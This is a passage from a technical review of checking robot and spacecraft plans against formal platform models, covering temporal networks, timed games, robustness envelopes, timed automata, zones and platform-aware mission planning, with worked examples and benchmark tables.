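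The larger case study is a spacecraft in orbit around a planet. It observes the surface when it is closest to the planet, undergoes maintenance when it is farthest away, and transmits data while a ground station is visible. Its instruments run one at a time, and each goes through warm-up, processing and turn-off. Each of these steps takes about 2 minutes, and in the most uncertain setting it can take up to 10 seconds longer. For that setting, Cesta and colleagues report these checking times, on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory:

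| Setting | 3-day plan | 10-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument, controller decides when steps end | 0.25 s | 0.40 s |
| One instrument, environment decides | 0.21 s | 0.38 s |
| Two instruments, controller decides when steps end | 2.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Two instruments, environment decides | 3.0 s | 8.2 s |

Letting the environment determine how long steps take adds little to the checking time, which grows moderately with the length of the plan. A second instrument, however, makes checking a 10-day plan about 20 times slower. Cesta and colleagues tried no more than two instruments, so the experiment does not show how the method would handle a spacecraft with six. The uncertainty they tested was also small, at most about 8% of a step, whereas Curiosity's activities finished 28% early on average.

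The winning strategy can also serve as the program that runs the plan. In *Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta generated such controllers for a rover that must take pictures in several places and send them to an orbiter. They varied the number of pictures from 1 to 5, the number of radio windows from 1 to 4, and the tolerance on each uncertain step from 0 to 20 seconds.

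Planning took longer with more radio windows, and the planner ran out of memory in a few of the hardest cases. But the plans for problems with many windows left little freedom in their timing, so UPPAAL-TIGA checked them quickly. Easy problems gave very flexible plans, which took longer to check. Orlandini and colleagues compared the time needed to generate a controller with the length of the plan, and they consider the method practical except with five pictures, or with three or four pictures and fewer than three radio windows.

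UPPAAL-TIGA can also search for the controller that finishes soonest. In simulations with a tolerance of 10 seconds, this cut the average duration of a one-picture mission with four radio windows from 139 to 94 seconds. The average for a five-picture mission with three windows fell only from 525 to 511 seconds. Orlandini and colleagues concluded that the gain was usually not worth the extra computation.

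Temporal networks have their own fast check, so the main reason to use games is that they can express more. Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues compared UPPAAL-TIGA with IxTeT, a planner that builds dynamically controllable networks, in *Planning Robust Temporal Plans*. In one example, a photographer waits for a film star who will leave a hotel at some time between 5 and 10 p.m. The picture can go to a newspaper before 8 or to a television channel after 11. A game strategy sends the picture at once if the star appears before 8, and otherwise waits until 11. A temporal network cannot represent this choice, so IxTeT's plan always waits until 11.

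Games can also represent the environment's choice between events. For example, after a museum robot describes one picture, the visitors may choose either of two others to see next. IxTeT cannot represent a task with two such outcomes.

One advantage of IxTeT is that it can leave the order of two independent tasks open, while UPPAAL-TIGA fixes the order. Its plans are also easier to repair if something happens that the model did not allow for. Because UPPAAL-TIGA did not represent why an action was useful, some of its strategies moved the rover's cameras up and down while the rover waited for the orbiter. Abdeddaïm and colleagues could prevent this by adding constraints to the model.

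### Robustness envelopes

Each of these checks gives a yes-or-no result for one set of bounds. Operators may also want to know how wrong the bounds can be before the plan fails. They can find this from the plan's robustness envelope, which is the set of all values of chosen quantities, such as durations or consumption rates, for which the plan still works.

We can work out the envelope for the two jobs and the 14-minute limit by hand. Let L be the longest time the long job can take and S the longest time the short job can take, currently 10 and 3 minutes. If the long job ends after 1 minute, the short job must start by minute 9 − S. The signal must come at least 6 minutes before that, so by minute 3 − S. In the slowest case, the short job ends at minute L + S, which is L + 2S − 3 minutes after the signal. This must not exceed 14, so the condition is L + 2S ≤ 17.

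With the current values, the left side is 16, which leaves a small margin. The long job could take up to 11 minutes, or the short job up to 3.5, but not both. An engineer who tested each delay separately would find it safe and could wrongly conclude that the plan tolerates both at once.

Computers can derive such conditions for larger networks. *Dynamic Controllability of CCTPUs* uses a modified version of Morris's cubic algorithm to extract the envelope within which a network is dynamically controllable.

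Uncertain rates of consumption need a different calculation. Suppose the rover's battery holds 400 watt-hours more than the operators' minimum, and a drive draws 200 watts for an hour and a half, using 300 watt-hours (again, invented numbers). If the drive took 25% longer or drew 25% more power, it would use 375 watt-hours, which is still safe. If both happened, it would use about 469, and the charge would fall below the minimum. The envelope is the set of all pairs with power × duration ≤ 400 watt-hours, and constraints on delays cannot express a product of two unknowns. A solver for nonlinear arithmetic can handle it, but the fast algorithms for temporal networks no longer apply.

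An envelope is also useful during the run. As long as the measured values stay inside it, the executive can continue with the plan. If they leave it, the planner should look for a new plan before the current one fails.

### What the bounds leave out

The guarantees from temporal networks hold only if the platform's uncertainty can be expressed as bounds on durations. Some delays, such as a wheel getting stuck in sand, have no sensible maximum. If the people choosing the bounds make them too narrow, a step's actual duration may fall outside them and the guarantee no longer applies, but if the bounds are too wide, there may be no controllable plan. For example, if the motors could take up to 80 minutes to warm up on a very cold morning, the drive would have to start after minute 80 and before minute 70, so no fixed start time would work.

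The methods also treat uncertain durations as independent. A cold morning slows all the heaters together, but a temporal network has to allow for one heater being slow while another is fast. This makes the check stricter than necessary, so it may reject a good plan.

A duration that depends on what the plan does is more dangerous. In the factory example, cooling takes 10 time units without a Cooldown action and 2 with one. With a bound of 2 to 10, the network would treat the cooling time as chance and reject plans that are safe with Cooldown. With a bound of 2, it would accept plans that omit Cooldown and cannot be executed. A modeller can give each case its own bound, and can also model the 30 minutes for which the motors stay warm as a maximum delay. Both require the modeller to know in advance which internal state the platform will be in at each step.

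Timed games are less limited in principle, because their automata can have internal states and the environment can choose between them. But in the spacecraft and rover experiments, the plan fixed the order of values on each timeline, and the environment could change only the times. Neither experiment included a component that, like the robot's communication unit, changes state on its own.

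## How is a finished plan checked against a formal model of the platform?

A timed automaton can describe a platform that changes state on its own, as the robot's radio does. Panjkovic and colleagues check a finished plan against such a model by turning the plan into an automaton too and running the two together. A model checker can then search everything that might happen while the platform carries out the plan.

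### The plan as an automaton

For a plan with fixed times, the construction goes like this:

1. Create one location (a state of the automaton) for each command. The plan is in a location while that command is the next one due. After the last command comes a location called "finished".
2. Add a global clock that starts at zero and that no transition resets. Each location has the invariant that this clock has not passed the time of the next command, so time cannot run past a command.
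3. Connect each location to the next with a transition that is possible only at the command's exact time. It happens together with a platform transition labeled with the same command. The platform cannot take a labeled transition at any other moment.
4. Let the platform take its internal transitions whenever its own guards allow. They do not change the plan's location.
5. Add a failure location. The combined automaton goes there if a command is due and the platform has no possible transition for it in its current state.

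The plan is executable if no behaviour leads to the failure location, and safe if none leads to a forbidden state. One search can therefore check both properties, and any path it finds to the failure location or a forbidden state is a counterexample.

The plan automaton can also store the planning model's facts and update them at each command, so the safety property can be written to compare the planning model with the platform model. In one of Panjkovic and colleagues' test problems, a plan has to recharge a battery fully, but the amount of charge each recharge adds is uncertain in the platform model. The property limits how far the planned charge and the actual charge may differ. Only plans with enough recharge actions are guaranteed to stay within that limit.

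The "finished" location has no time limit, so the platform can continue to take internal steps there. If forbidden states still count there, the check also covers cases such as a heater that the plan leaves on causing damage an hour later. Panjkovic and colleagues' program solved 119 planning problems when the safety requirement ended with the last command and 122 when it continued, so the stricter definition did not reduce the number solved.

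When a plan has several commands at the same instant, the plan automaton also marks each command as it happens and moves on only when it has marked them all. The checker tries every order, of which there are six for three commands, and the plan fails if the platform rejects a command in any of them.

### The rover radio

In the radio problem of Panjkovic and colleagues, a move to a neighbouring site takes 1 time unit and a move to any other site takes 100. Suppose the sites are numbered in order and the robot has to send messages from sites 0 and 2. The radio could look like this, with a clock r (this is a simplified version, with an invented message length of 2 units):

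- QUIET is the initial state. The command "start message" leads to SENDING.
- SENDING lasts until the command "end message", which leads to AWAKE and resets r.
- AWAKE has the invariant r ≤ 30. "Start message" leads back to SENDING. If no such command has come when r reaches 30, an internal transition leads to STANDBY.
- STANDBY also accepts "start message", but the command leads to WAKING, which is the forbidden state.

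The commands for moving are possible in every state and do not affect the radio. Here are two valid plans:

| Command | Through site 1 | Directly to site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start first message | 1 | 1 |
| End first message | 3 | 3 |
| Start move | 4 | 4 |
| End move at site 1 | 5 | |
| Start next move | 6 | |
| End move at site 2 | 7 | 104 |
| Start second message | 8 | 105 |
| End second message | 10 | 107 |

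The plan through site 1 passes because its second message starts 5 units after the first one ends, while the radio is still awake. The radio goes into standby at time 40, long after the plan has finished, but standby is allowed.

The direct plan has one action fewer, so a planner that minimizes the number of actions would choose it. For this plan, the checker returns a counterexample:

| Time | Step | Next command | Radio |
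|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | initial state | start first message | QUIET |
| 1 | start first message | end first message | SENDING |
| 3 | end first message | start move | AWAKE |
| 4 | start move | end move | AWAKE |
| 33 | internal step | end move | STANDBY |
| 104 | end move | start second message | STANDBY |
| 105 | start second message | end second message | WAKING (forbidden) |

The radio accepts the command at 105, so the plan reaches a forbidden state without reaching the failure location. If the model had no transition from STANDBY to WAKING, the radio would reject the second message and the same plan would end in the failure location. Engineers can often express a requirement either way, as a forbidden state or as a command the platform rejects. For example, in one version of Panjkovic and colleagues' factory problem, the platform stops accepting Work commands after the deadline.

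Avoiding long moves is not always enough, because too many short moves between messages also let the radio go into standby. With 1 unit between commands, as in the table, the robot can make up to 14 short moves between messages, and the second message then starts 29 units after the first one ends. With 15 moves, the second message would start after 31 units, when the radio would be in standby. If the gaps between commands were much shorter, the robot could make 29 moves. A message exactly 30 units after the last one also fails the check, because the radio may already have gone into standby at that instant.

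A mistake in the platform model can make a bad plan pass. Suppose an engineer writes the invariant r ≤ 30 for AWAKE but forgets the transition to STANDBY. Time in the model then cannot go past 33, because the radio can neither stay in AWAKE nor leave it. The search never reaches the command at 105, so it finds no failure and the direct plan passes. To catch such mistakes, the engineer can also use the checker to test whether the plan can reach "finished". Here it cannot, which shows that the model gets stuck.

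### How zones cover infinitely many clock values

The radio model allows only one behaviour for each of these plans, but the motor heater allows infinitely many because warming can take any time from 40 to 60 minutes. A checker can handle all these behaviours at once with a zone, which is a set of clock values defined by limits on the clocks' values and on the differences between them.

Let g be the time in minutes since warming started and c the heater's clock, which restarts when the motors become warm. In the state WARM, the possible values form this zone:

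*40 ≤ g − c ≤ 60 and 0 ≤ c ≤ 30*

The heater switches itself off when c reaches 30, which happens when g is between 70 and 90. The checker therefore gets the same results as the hand calculation. The drive at 12:05 (g = 65) passes, and the drive at 12:15 (g = 75) can lead to the failure location.

These limits have the same form as the constraints in a simple temporal network, so the checker can use the same shortest-path method to tighten them and check whether any clock values satisfy them. In the direct radio plan, for example, r is at most 30 in AWAKE and the global clock is 3 units ahead of r. The global clock is therefore at most 33, so the radio cannot still be awake when the move ends at 104.

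The older method groups clock readings into regions, as in the example with 44 groups for two clocks. The master's thesis *Transforming Robotic Plans with Timed Automata to Solve Temporal Platform Constraints* (Viehmann, 2019) compares the two methods on a robot camera with three states and two clocks. The camera has 860 regions for each state, while the zone method needs only six symbolic states (pairs of a state and a zone) in total. The same counting method gives 19,812 regions for each combination of plan location and radio state in the direct radio plan. With zones, the search needs seven symbolic states, one for each row in the counterexample.

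A search over zones may never end, because a clock that keeps growing can produce new zones forever. *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022) describes two remedies. The model checker UPPAAL uses extrapolation, which ignores differences between clock values larger than any number in the model's guards and invariants. The open-source tool TChecker instead skips a zone if one it has already explored allows at least the same behaviour.

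### Cost and decidability

Alur and Dill proved that deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Adding components increases the work especially quickly because their states multiply. Ten components with five states each have almost ten million combined states, even without clock values.

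Viehmann lists several small extensions to timed automata that can make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every model. If guards may limit both the sum and the difference of two clocks, reachability is undecidable for automata with four or more clocks. Allowing transitions that add 1 to a clock keeps the problem decidable for models that never compare two clocks, but makes it undecidable for models that do. Allowing transitions that subtract 1 makes it undecidable in both cases.

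Clocks alone can't represent positions or battery charge, so Panjkovic and colleagues extended their check to models with real-valued variables and arithmetic, such as the truck whose distance depends on its weight. No algorithm can decide for every such model whether a given state is reachable. The model checker nuXmv tries to build a proof of safety from a simplified version of the model. Whenever that version produces a counterexample that the full model rules out, nuXmv refines the simplified version and tries again. This search may never end, but any answer it gives is correct for the model.

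Even in these richer models, only clocks change while time passes. The truck's position, for instance, jumps to its new value when the drive ends. If a modeller treated battery charge the same way, the check would miss dips in charge between events, which the validator VAL tests for.

Limiting the number of steps also ensures that the search ends. The earlier programs of Panjkovic and colleagues searched only platform behaviours with at most a fixed number of steps per command, which ranged from 2 to 5 in their experiments. A limited search can miss counterexamples. The one for the direct radio plan has six steps, so the plan would pass a search that stopped after five.

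In a later test, Panjkovic and colleagues found that those programs returned wrong plans for many problems when the limit was 2. They then worked out by hand how high the limit had to be for each type of problem, which is not easy in general. With these limits, the earlier programs solved 1 and 3 problems, while the new program, which needs no limit, solved 94, including 40 of the rover radio problems.

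### Adding platform actions to a plan

Sometimes a plan needs only a small addition to work, such as a command that switches on the camera in time. *Transforming Robotic Plans with Timed Automata to Solve Temporal Platform Constraints*, a 2021 paper by Viehmann, Hofmann and Lakemeyer based on the thesis, uses a model checker to find such additions. Their program keeps the plan's actions in the same order, chooses their times and inserts platform actions between them.

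An engineer describes the platform as a timed automaton and connects it to the plan with rules in metric temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens when and for how long. The program accepts three kinds of rule:

| What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|
| When an action happens | The plan starts within 30 seconds |
| The time between two actions | Driving takes 30 to 45 seconds, and picking up the object follows without a pause |
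| The platform's states between two actions | The camera is off during the drive, except possibly in the last 4 seconds, and is running throughout the pick |

The program then works as follows:

1. Turn the plan into a line of states, one for each action, and add clocks for the rules about times.
2. Replace each of these states with a copy of the platform model. The platform can move around within a copy, and each plan action leads to the same platform state in the next copy.
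3. Remove the states and transitions that would break a rule about the platform. If a rule requires several phases, such as "off" and then "anything for up to 4 seconds", make a copy for each phase.
4. Ask UPPAAL for a path to the end of the plan, and convert the path into a list of actions with times.

Viehmann and colleagues prove that such a path exists exactly when some choice of times and platform actions satisfies all the rules. The camera in their example takes 2 to 4 seconds to start and can run for up to 30 seconds. If the robot drives from second 0 to second 30 and picks up the object from second 30 to second 45, one solution is to switch the camera on at second 27 and have it running at second 29.5.

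They tested the program on plans from the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition in which robots carry workpieces between machines. The platform models include dependencies that the robot's low-level software could not handle without knowing the plan:

- The camera disturbs an infrared sensor in the gripper, so it must be off for two seconds before the robot uses the sensor.
- The gripper needs a 20-second calibration after two uses, but not while it is carrying a workpiece to a machine's conveyor belt.
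- The robot must instruct a machine after delivering a workpiece and before collecting it again, and the machine needs 30 seconds to prepare.

Hofmann gives the total times for plans with 50 actions:

| Platform models | States in the automaton | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 655 | 0.54 s |
| Camera and gripper | 2,660 | 2.2 s |
| Camera, gripper and one machine | 4,566 | 5.5 s |
| Camera, gripper and four machines | 13,883 | 41.7 s |

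In the largest case, UPPAAL's search took 9 seconds, while building and loading the automaton took more than 30. With just the camera and gripper, a plan with 150 actions took 15.5 seconds and one with 300 took 53.1. This is fast enough for checking a plan before a run, but checking a plan for four machines is already slow for a robot that has to change its plan often.

Viehmann also tried keeping the plan and the platform components as separate automata for UPPAAL to combine, but the resulting problem was too complex to solve. Building the copies explicitly makes the automaton larger but guides the search.

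A household test in which a robot clears cups from a table supports leaving platform details out of the planning model. The robot has to align itself with the furniture, scan surfaces and back away before it drives off. Viehmann and colleagues compared a planner that handled all these steps with one that planned only the basic actions and left the rest to their program. The second method took slightly longer on small tasks but much less time on large ones.

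### Some run or every run?

Viehmann and colleagues check whether the platform has at least one behaviour that fits the plan and the rules. UPPAAL chooses that behaviour, including how long the camera takes to start, which is 2.5 seconds in the solution above. If the camera really takes 3.5 seconds, it is ready at 30.5 seconds, and the robot starts to pick up the object without it. Viehmann acknowledges this limitation and notes that the checker could even require an action to last longer than it physically does. The program can recalculate the remaining times when an action starts late, but this helps only if some behaviour can still fit the plan and the rules.

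Switching the camera on at second 26 would work if the drive always took 30 seconds, but it can take up to 45. If it takes 40, the camera must stay off until second 36, so no fixed time works in every case. Viehmann points out that a rule about what must happen before an uncontrollable event usually cannot be guaranteed. An engineer could relax the rules here by letting the robot pause between driving and picking up the object.

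What the check must show therefore depends on what determines the details that the plan leaves open. If the robot's software schedules the gripper calibration, one acceptable behaviour is enough, because the software can follow it. Every possible behaviour must be acceptable if the hardware or the weather determines how long something takes.

Most platforms have both kinds of choice. For this case, Hofmann also developed a method that looks for a controller that works whatever the environment does. It scales poorly, partly because it has to consider every possible action of the environment, while the other method can stop at the first good path. Hofmann attributes part of the difference to the software, since the controller method uses a new tool that lacks many of UPPAAL's optimizations.

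An engineer can also combine the two questions. If no behaviour of the platform fits the plan, the engineer doesn't need to check them all. If one does, the engineer can add the platform actions from that behaviour to the plan as commands with fixed times, then check the extended plan against every behaviour. For example, a command to switch the camera on at second 27 would fail this second check, because the camera may need more than 3 seconds to start.

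## How can a planner be made to return only plans the platform can run safely?

When a plan fails the platform check, running the planner again rarely produces a better one, because the planner's model has not changed. In the factory example, nothing in that model makes the Cooldown action useful. Panjkovic and colleagues therefore made the platform check part of the search for a plan, a task they call platform-aware mission planning. Its inputs are a planning problem with durative actions and a goal, a timed automaton that models the platform, and a set of forbidden states. The output is a time-triggered plan that is valid, executable and safe.

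Two programs were written for this task. One uses a single formula, and the other uses a loop between a planner and a checker.

### One formula for the plan and the platform

The rover's motor heater gives a small version of the formula. The motors take 40 to 60 minutes to warm up and then stay warm for 30. Let w be the warm-up time and d the time from the start of warming to the drive command, both in minutes. To check a finished plan, a solver gets d and looks for a bad w. To find a plan, it has to find d as well:

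*There is a d such that, for every w: if 40 ≤ w ≤ 60, then w < d < w + 30.*

A solver could return 65, which means driving at 12:05. Without the "if", no d could satisfy the formula, because d would also have to work for warm-up times the heater never takes, such as 500 minutes.

The full formula has the same shape with many more unknowns. The actions, their start times and their durations are on the "there is" side, and the platform's state and clock values at each step of its run are on the "for every" side. For a plan with h commands, the platform's run has κ × h steps, where κ (kappa) is a number the user fixes in advance. The run has to be longer than the plan because the platform takes internal steps between commands.

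The formula combines five parts:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | The chosen actions obey the planning model and reach the goal |
| Possible run | The platform starts in its initial state, and every step obeys the guards and invariants |
| Compliance | The run contains each command up to a given point at its planned time, and no other commands |
| Applicability | The platform can accept the next command at its planned time |
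| Safety | No state up to the time of the last command is forbidden |

Put together, they read:

*There is a valid plan such that, for every sequence of platform states and clock values:*

- *for each command, if the sequence is a possible run that complies with all earlier commands, the platform can accept this command at its time;*
- *if the sequence is a possible run that complies with the whole plan, it contains no forbidden state.*

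The formula has to treat the commands one by one, requiring the platform to accept each command in runs that comply with the earlier ones. In the factory plan with the short pause, the platform refuses the fourth command after the first three, so the plan fails the check. If the formula covered only runs that comply with the whole plan, this plan would pass, because no run includes all six commands and so none could violate the formula.

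The program starts with a small plan length h. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no plan of that length works, and the program tries a larger h. If no plan of any length works, the program runs forever.

### A loop between a planner and a checker

The other program leaves the planning to TAMER, an existing planner for durative actions. A loop that only forbade each failed plan and asked for another could run forever, because the planner could return the same actions with slightly different times. After the short-pause plan fails with its second Work step at time 22, the planner could propose 22.5, then 22.25, and so on. Even if all times were whole numbers and the process had to start at 0 and end by 60, the same six commands could be timed in 1,140 ways, all of which fail.

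TAMER avoids this by returning a flexible plan, which fixes the order of the commands and stores the limits on their times as a simple temporal network. One flexible plan covers all 1,140 timings and every fractional timing between them. The loop then works as follows:

1. TAMER finds a flexible plan from the planning model alone.
2. The checker takes the first command and asks an SMT solver whether it can happen at a time that works for every platform behaviour. It repeats this with the first two commands, the first three, and so on.
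3. If the solver finds times for the whole plan, the program returns the plan with those times.
4. If no times work for the first few commands, the program adds this sequence to a list of forbidden beginnings, which Panjkovic and colleagues call bad prefixes. TAMER searches again and drops every partial plan that starts with one of them.

The checker's formula is simpler than the other program's because it already contains the order of the commands, so the solver only has to choose their times.

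For the factory plan without Cooldown, the checks go like this:

| Commands so far | Times that work |
|---|---|
| Process starts | for example, 0 |
| First Work starts | for example, 0 and 1 |
| First Work ends | for example, 0, 1 and 21 |
| Second Work starts | for example, 0, 1, 21 and 31 |
| Second Work ends | none: it always ends after 50, when the platform can enter the forbidden state |

These five commands become a forbidden beginning, and the checker never reaches the sixth. Ruling out every plan that starts with them is correct because later commands cannot undo a refusal or a forbidden state and can only add further limits on the earlier times. The checker tests the shortest beginnings first, so it finds the one that rules out the most plans.

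TAMER receives the forbidden sequence but not the reason for it, so nothing in its model changes to show that a component is hot. If the next plan runs Cooldown before the first Work step, it begins differently, so the checker has to examine it separately. The planner also has to keep exploring after an action that changes nothing in its model, such as Cooldown. Many planners save time by dropping any state they have already reached, but a planner that dropped the state after Cooldown would never find the plan that works.

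### How the formula and the loop compare

Panjkovic and colleagues tested both programs on problems they designed. In the rover problems, they varied the number of sites and which sites needed a message. In the factory problems, they varied the number of Work steps and the deadline. They modelled the factory in two ways, with the deadline either in the planning model or in the platform model. Each program had 4 hours and 20 gigabytes of memory per problem.

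The number of problems solved depends heavily on κ:

| Platform steps per command (κ) | Formula | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 63 |
| 3 | 22 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |
| All | 87 | 130 |

The totals count a problem again for each κ, so the loop solved fewer than 130 different problems. It still solved more than the formula at every κ, and it was faster. It needed between 1 and 8 rounds. Panjkovic and colleagues had expected it to do well if the number of rounds was small, since checking one flexible plan takes much less computation than searching for a plan inside the formula. Each test problem has one or two hidden platform rules. A platform with dozens could require many more rounds, because a forbidden beginning describes only one way of breaking a rule.

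The loop solved 63 problems with κ at 2 but only 13 with κ at 5, and neither program solved any factory problem at 5. For a plan with 10 commands, this change lengthens the platform run from 20 steps to 50. The formula places the run under "for every", so the solver has to show that no sequence of that length is a bad run. Users cannot safely avoid this extra work by choosing a small κ, because the solver would then miss any failure that takes the platform more steps.

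### A truck that stops halfway

Panjkovic and colleagues extended the method by removing the limit κ. They also allowed platform models to have real-valued variables, and safety properties to compare the planning model with the platform model. Their truck example needs both additions.

The truck has to take two packages from position 0 to position 200. The planning model assumes that any drive of 100 to 500 time units gets there. In the platform model, a drive of length c moves the truck by c/W, where the weight W is 1 plus the number of packages on board. So the same drive can end in different places:

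| Packages on board | Length of drive | Position in planning model | Position in platform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 67 |
| 2 | 500 | 200 | 167 |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The safety property requires that the truck unload only within 10 units of a stop, and that its position when it unloads be the same in both models. The drives with two packages break the first requirement because they end between stops. The 200-unit drive with one package breaks only the second. An engineer would probably allow a tolerance in the second requirement too, because an exact match would require the drive with one package to last exactly 400 units, and no real truck can be timed that precisely.

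Panjkovic and colleagues give this solution:

| Time | Action | Position afterwards, in both models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | load one package | 0 |
| 2 to 402 | drive to the third stop | 200 |
| 403 to 404 | unload | 200 |
| 405 to 605 | drive back empty | 0 |
| 606 to 607 | load the other package | 0 |
| 608 to 1,008 | drive to the third stop | 200 |
| 1,009 to 1,010 | unload | 200 |

The two models also allow a faster plan. The truck can carry both packages and stop halfway, making two drives that each last 300 time units and cover a distance of 300/3 = 100. With gaps of 1 unit between actions, the plan finishes at time 609. A plan does not have to be fast to count as a solution, and the program returns the first plan that passes. Operators who need a fast plan would have to add a deadline or keep searching after the first success.

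### Carving away unsafe timings

Without κ, the platform's run has no fixed length, so the program cannot write it into a single formula. Instead, it uses the model checker nuXmv to search the combined automaton of plan and platform. Each run of this automaton can start with any command times that the flexible plan allows, and keeps those times throughout. A counterexample therefore contains specific command times as well as the platform's steps.

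Forbidding only that timing would bring back the problem of endless small changes. The program instead works out every timing for which the same sequence of steps could happen, and removes them all. Suppose a flexible plan allows the rover's drive to start anywhere from 30 to 90 minutes after warming starts. The checks could go like this:

| Check | Counterexample | Drive times removed | Drive times left |
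|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The motors are warm after 42 minutes, the heater is off after 72, and the drive command comes after 75 | 70 and later | from 30 to just under 70 |
| 2 | The drive command comes after 50 minutes, but the motors need 55 | 60 and earlier | strictly between 60 and 70 |
| 3 | none | none | strictly between 60 and 70 |

In the first counterexample, the heater starts warming, reaches WARM, switches off and then blocks the drive. This sequence is possible if some warm-up time w satisfies 40 ≤ w ≤ 60 and w + 30 ≤ d. Such a w exists exactly when d is at least 70, so the program removes all values of d from 70 up at once.

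In general, let t stand for the command times and c for the clock values along the run. The program builds a formula φ(t, c) that is true when the steps of the counterexample are possible with these values. It then keeps only the timings that satisfy

*ψ(t) and not (there is a c such that φ(t, c)),*

where ψ(t) describes the timings left from earlier checks. Every timing it removes has a counterexample, so it never removes a good one.

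As in the older loop, the program checks the first command, then the first two, and so on, carrying the remaining timings forward at each step. If none remain, the commands so far become a forbidden beginning. If some remain after the last command, the program picks one and returns a time-triggered plan. Every timing in the remaining set is safe, so operators could switch to another one without a new check. In the heater example, they could move the drive from 12:05 to 12:08.

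Each new counterexample must contain a different sequence of steps, because the program has removed all timings that allow the earlier sequences. But a platform that can repeat a cycle any number of times may have infinitely many such sequences, so the program may never finish removing timings.

### What the extended program solved

Panjkovic and colleagues added two kinds of test problem for the comparison with the older programs. The truck problems resemble the example above, with more stops and packages. In the repair problems, a machine has to fix several objects. One attempt is always enough to fix an object in the planning model, but in the platform model it can take several, up to a set maximum. A safe plan therefore has to include more repair attempts than the planning model requires.

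They ran the older programs once with κ = 2 and once with sufficiently high limits. The table shows how many problems each program returned a plan for:

| Problems | Formula, κ = 2 | Loop, κ = 2 | Formula, correct limit | Loop, correct limit | Extended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover radio | 35 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Factory | 14 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Repair | 10 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 27 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
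| Total | 59 | 79 | 1 | 3 | 94 |

The 59 and 79 include wrong plans that a limit of 2 lets through, so the fair comparison for someone who needs a guarantee is 94 against 1 and 3. The extended program's lead over the older loop with κ = 2 comes entirely from the repair and truck problems. On the rover and factory problems, the loop returned 63 plans and the extended program 51. An unsound check can be quicker because it examines less, so returning fewer plans on these problems is one drawback of the guarantee.

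The older programs cannot express safety properties that compare the two models. The extended program also solved 25 problems with such properties, 14 about a battery with uncertain charging and 11 about trucks. The comparison seems to make a problem harder, as the program solved 16 truck problems when the safety properties did not include it.

All these problems were invented to test the method, and none is based on the model of a particular rover or factory. They are good evidence that the extended program does better than the older ones, but weak evidence about real spacecraft, whose models have many more components and would probably need more rounds and longer checks. To try the method, an engineer also has to write two models, one in a planning language such as PDDL 2.1 and one in nuXmv's input language.

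### What the proofs guarantee

Panjkovic and colleagues prove that the two older programs are sound, meaning that any plan they return is valid, executable and safe, and complete, meaning that they will eventually return such a plan if one exists. The proofs assume that no platform run needs more than κ steps per command, so they do not apply if the user sets κ too low. This is how a program with a soundness proof could return wrong plans in the later experiments.

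For the extended program, Panjkovic and colleagues prove only soundness, but their proof holds for any number of platform steps. If the platform could refuse a command in the returned plan or reach a forbidden state, the combined automaton would contain a run in which this happens. But the program returns a plan only after nuXmv has proved that no such run exists.

The proof assumes that the planner and the model checker are correct. It also covers only the algorithm, not the Python program that implements it, so a bug in the code could still let a bad plan through. The finished plan is easier to trust than the search that produced it, because an engineer can validate the plan with a separate validator and check it against the platform model with a different model checker.

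If the program has found nothing after four hours, the lack of a completeness result also means that users cannot tell whether no safe plan exists or the search needs more time. For platform models with unrestricted arithmetic, no algorithm could always tell which is true, since even checking one finished plan is undecidable.

### Related methods

*Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible initial state and for every uncertain effect of its actions. The planner tracks the set of states the machine could be in. It may apply an action only if the action's preconditions hold in every state in the set, and it then replaces the set with all the states the action could lead to. At the end of the plan, every state in the set must be a goal state. For example, if a valve may be open or closed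 and there is no sensor, "close the valve" is a conformant plan for closing it, but "turn the valve to its other position" is not.

Platform-aware planning requires the same kind of certainty as conformant planning, but the uncertainty comes from what the platform does between commands. In conformant planning, it comes from the initial state or an action's outcome, so each action leads directly to a new set of possible states. A platform can take several internal steps between two commands, and which steps it takes may depend on how much time passes. For instance, the robot's radio goes into standby after 30 time units without a command.

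Chrpa and Karpas (2026), in *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature*, come closer to this. They look for action sequences that succeed even if nature acts as an opponent and causes any finite number of events after each action. Their two methods are complete, and they return the lowest-cost robust plan when combined with a standard search algorithm and a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost. The plans list actions in order but lack the start times and durations that the platform check needs.

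Chrpa and Karpas point out an advantage of robust plans, which is that the machine can carry them out without sensing its surroundings. The same is true of Panjkovic and colleagues' time-triggered plans. But some tasks cannot be done this way. If the rover's motors stayed warm for only 15 minutes, for example, the executive would have to wait for a signal from the heater. A planner for such tasks would have to return a strategy, as in the timed games, and a strategy is harder to find and review than a list of times.

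An earlier framework also covers what happens after the plan has started. In *A Comprehensive Approach to On-Board Autonomy Verification and Validation*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2009) use one formal model of the platform to generate and validate plans, monitor their execution and diagnose faults. They tested their software on a planetary rover and an orbiting spacecraft, including runs on a spacecraft simulator. Bozzano, Cimatti and Roveri (2021) later extended the framework to identify faults and recover from them, and they report three case studies. The framework's platform model has a finite number of states, with added functions that estimate resource use. Panjkovic and colleagues can describe timing and internal behaviour in more detail, but their method ends once the plan is ready.

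### A similar loop for moving robots

*Interleaving Scheduling and Motion Planning with Incremental Learning of Symbolic Space-Time Motion Abstractions* (Tosello, Bit-Monnot and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same research group, uses a similar loop for a different kind of check. It studies robots that share a workspace, such as a warehouse, and whose jobs are known in advance. A scheduler decides when each robot does what, and a motion planner then looks for paths that let the robots keep to the schedule without colliding. The paper was accepted for the 2026 planning conference, ICAPS, whose list of accepted papers includes no title on platform-aware mission planning.

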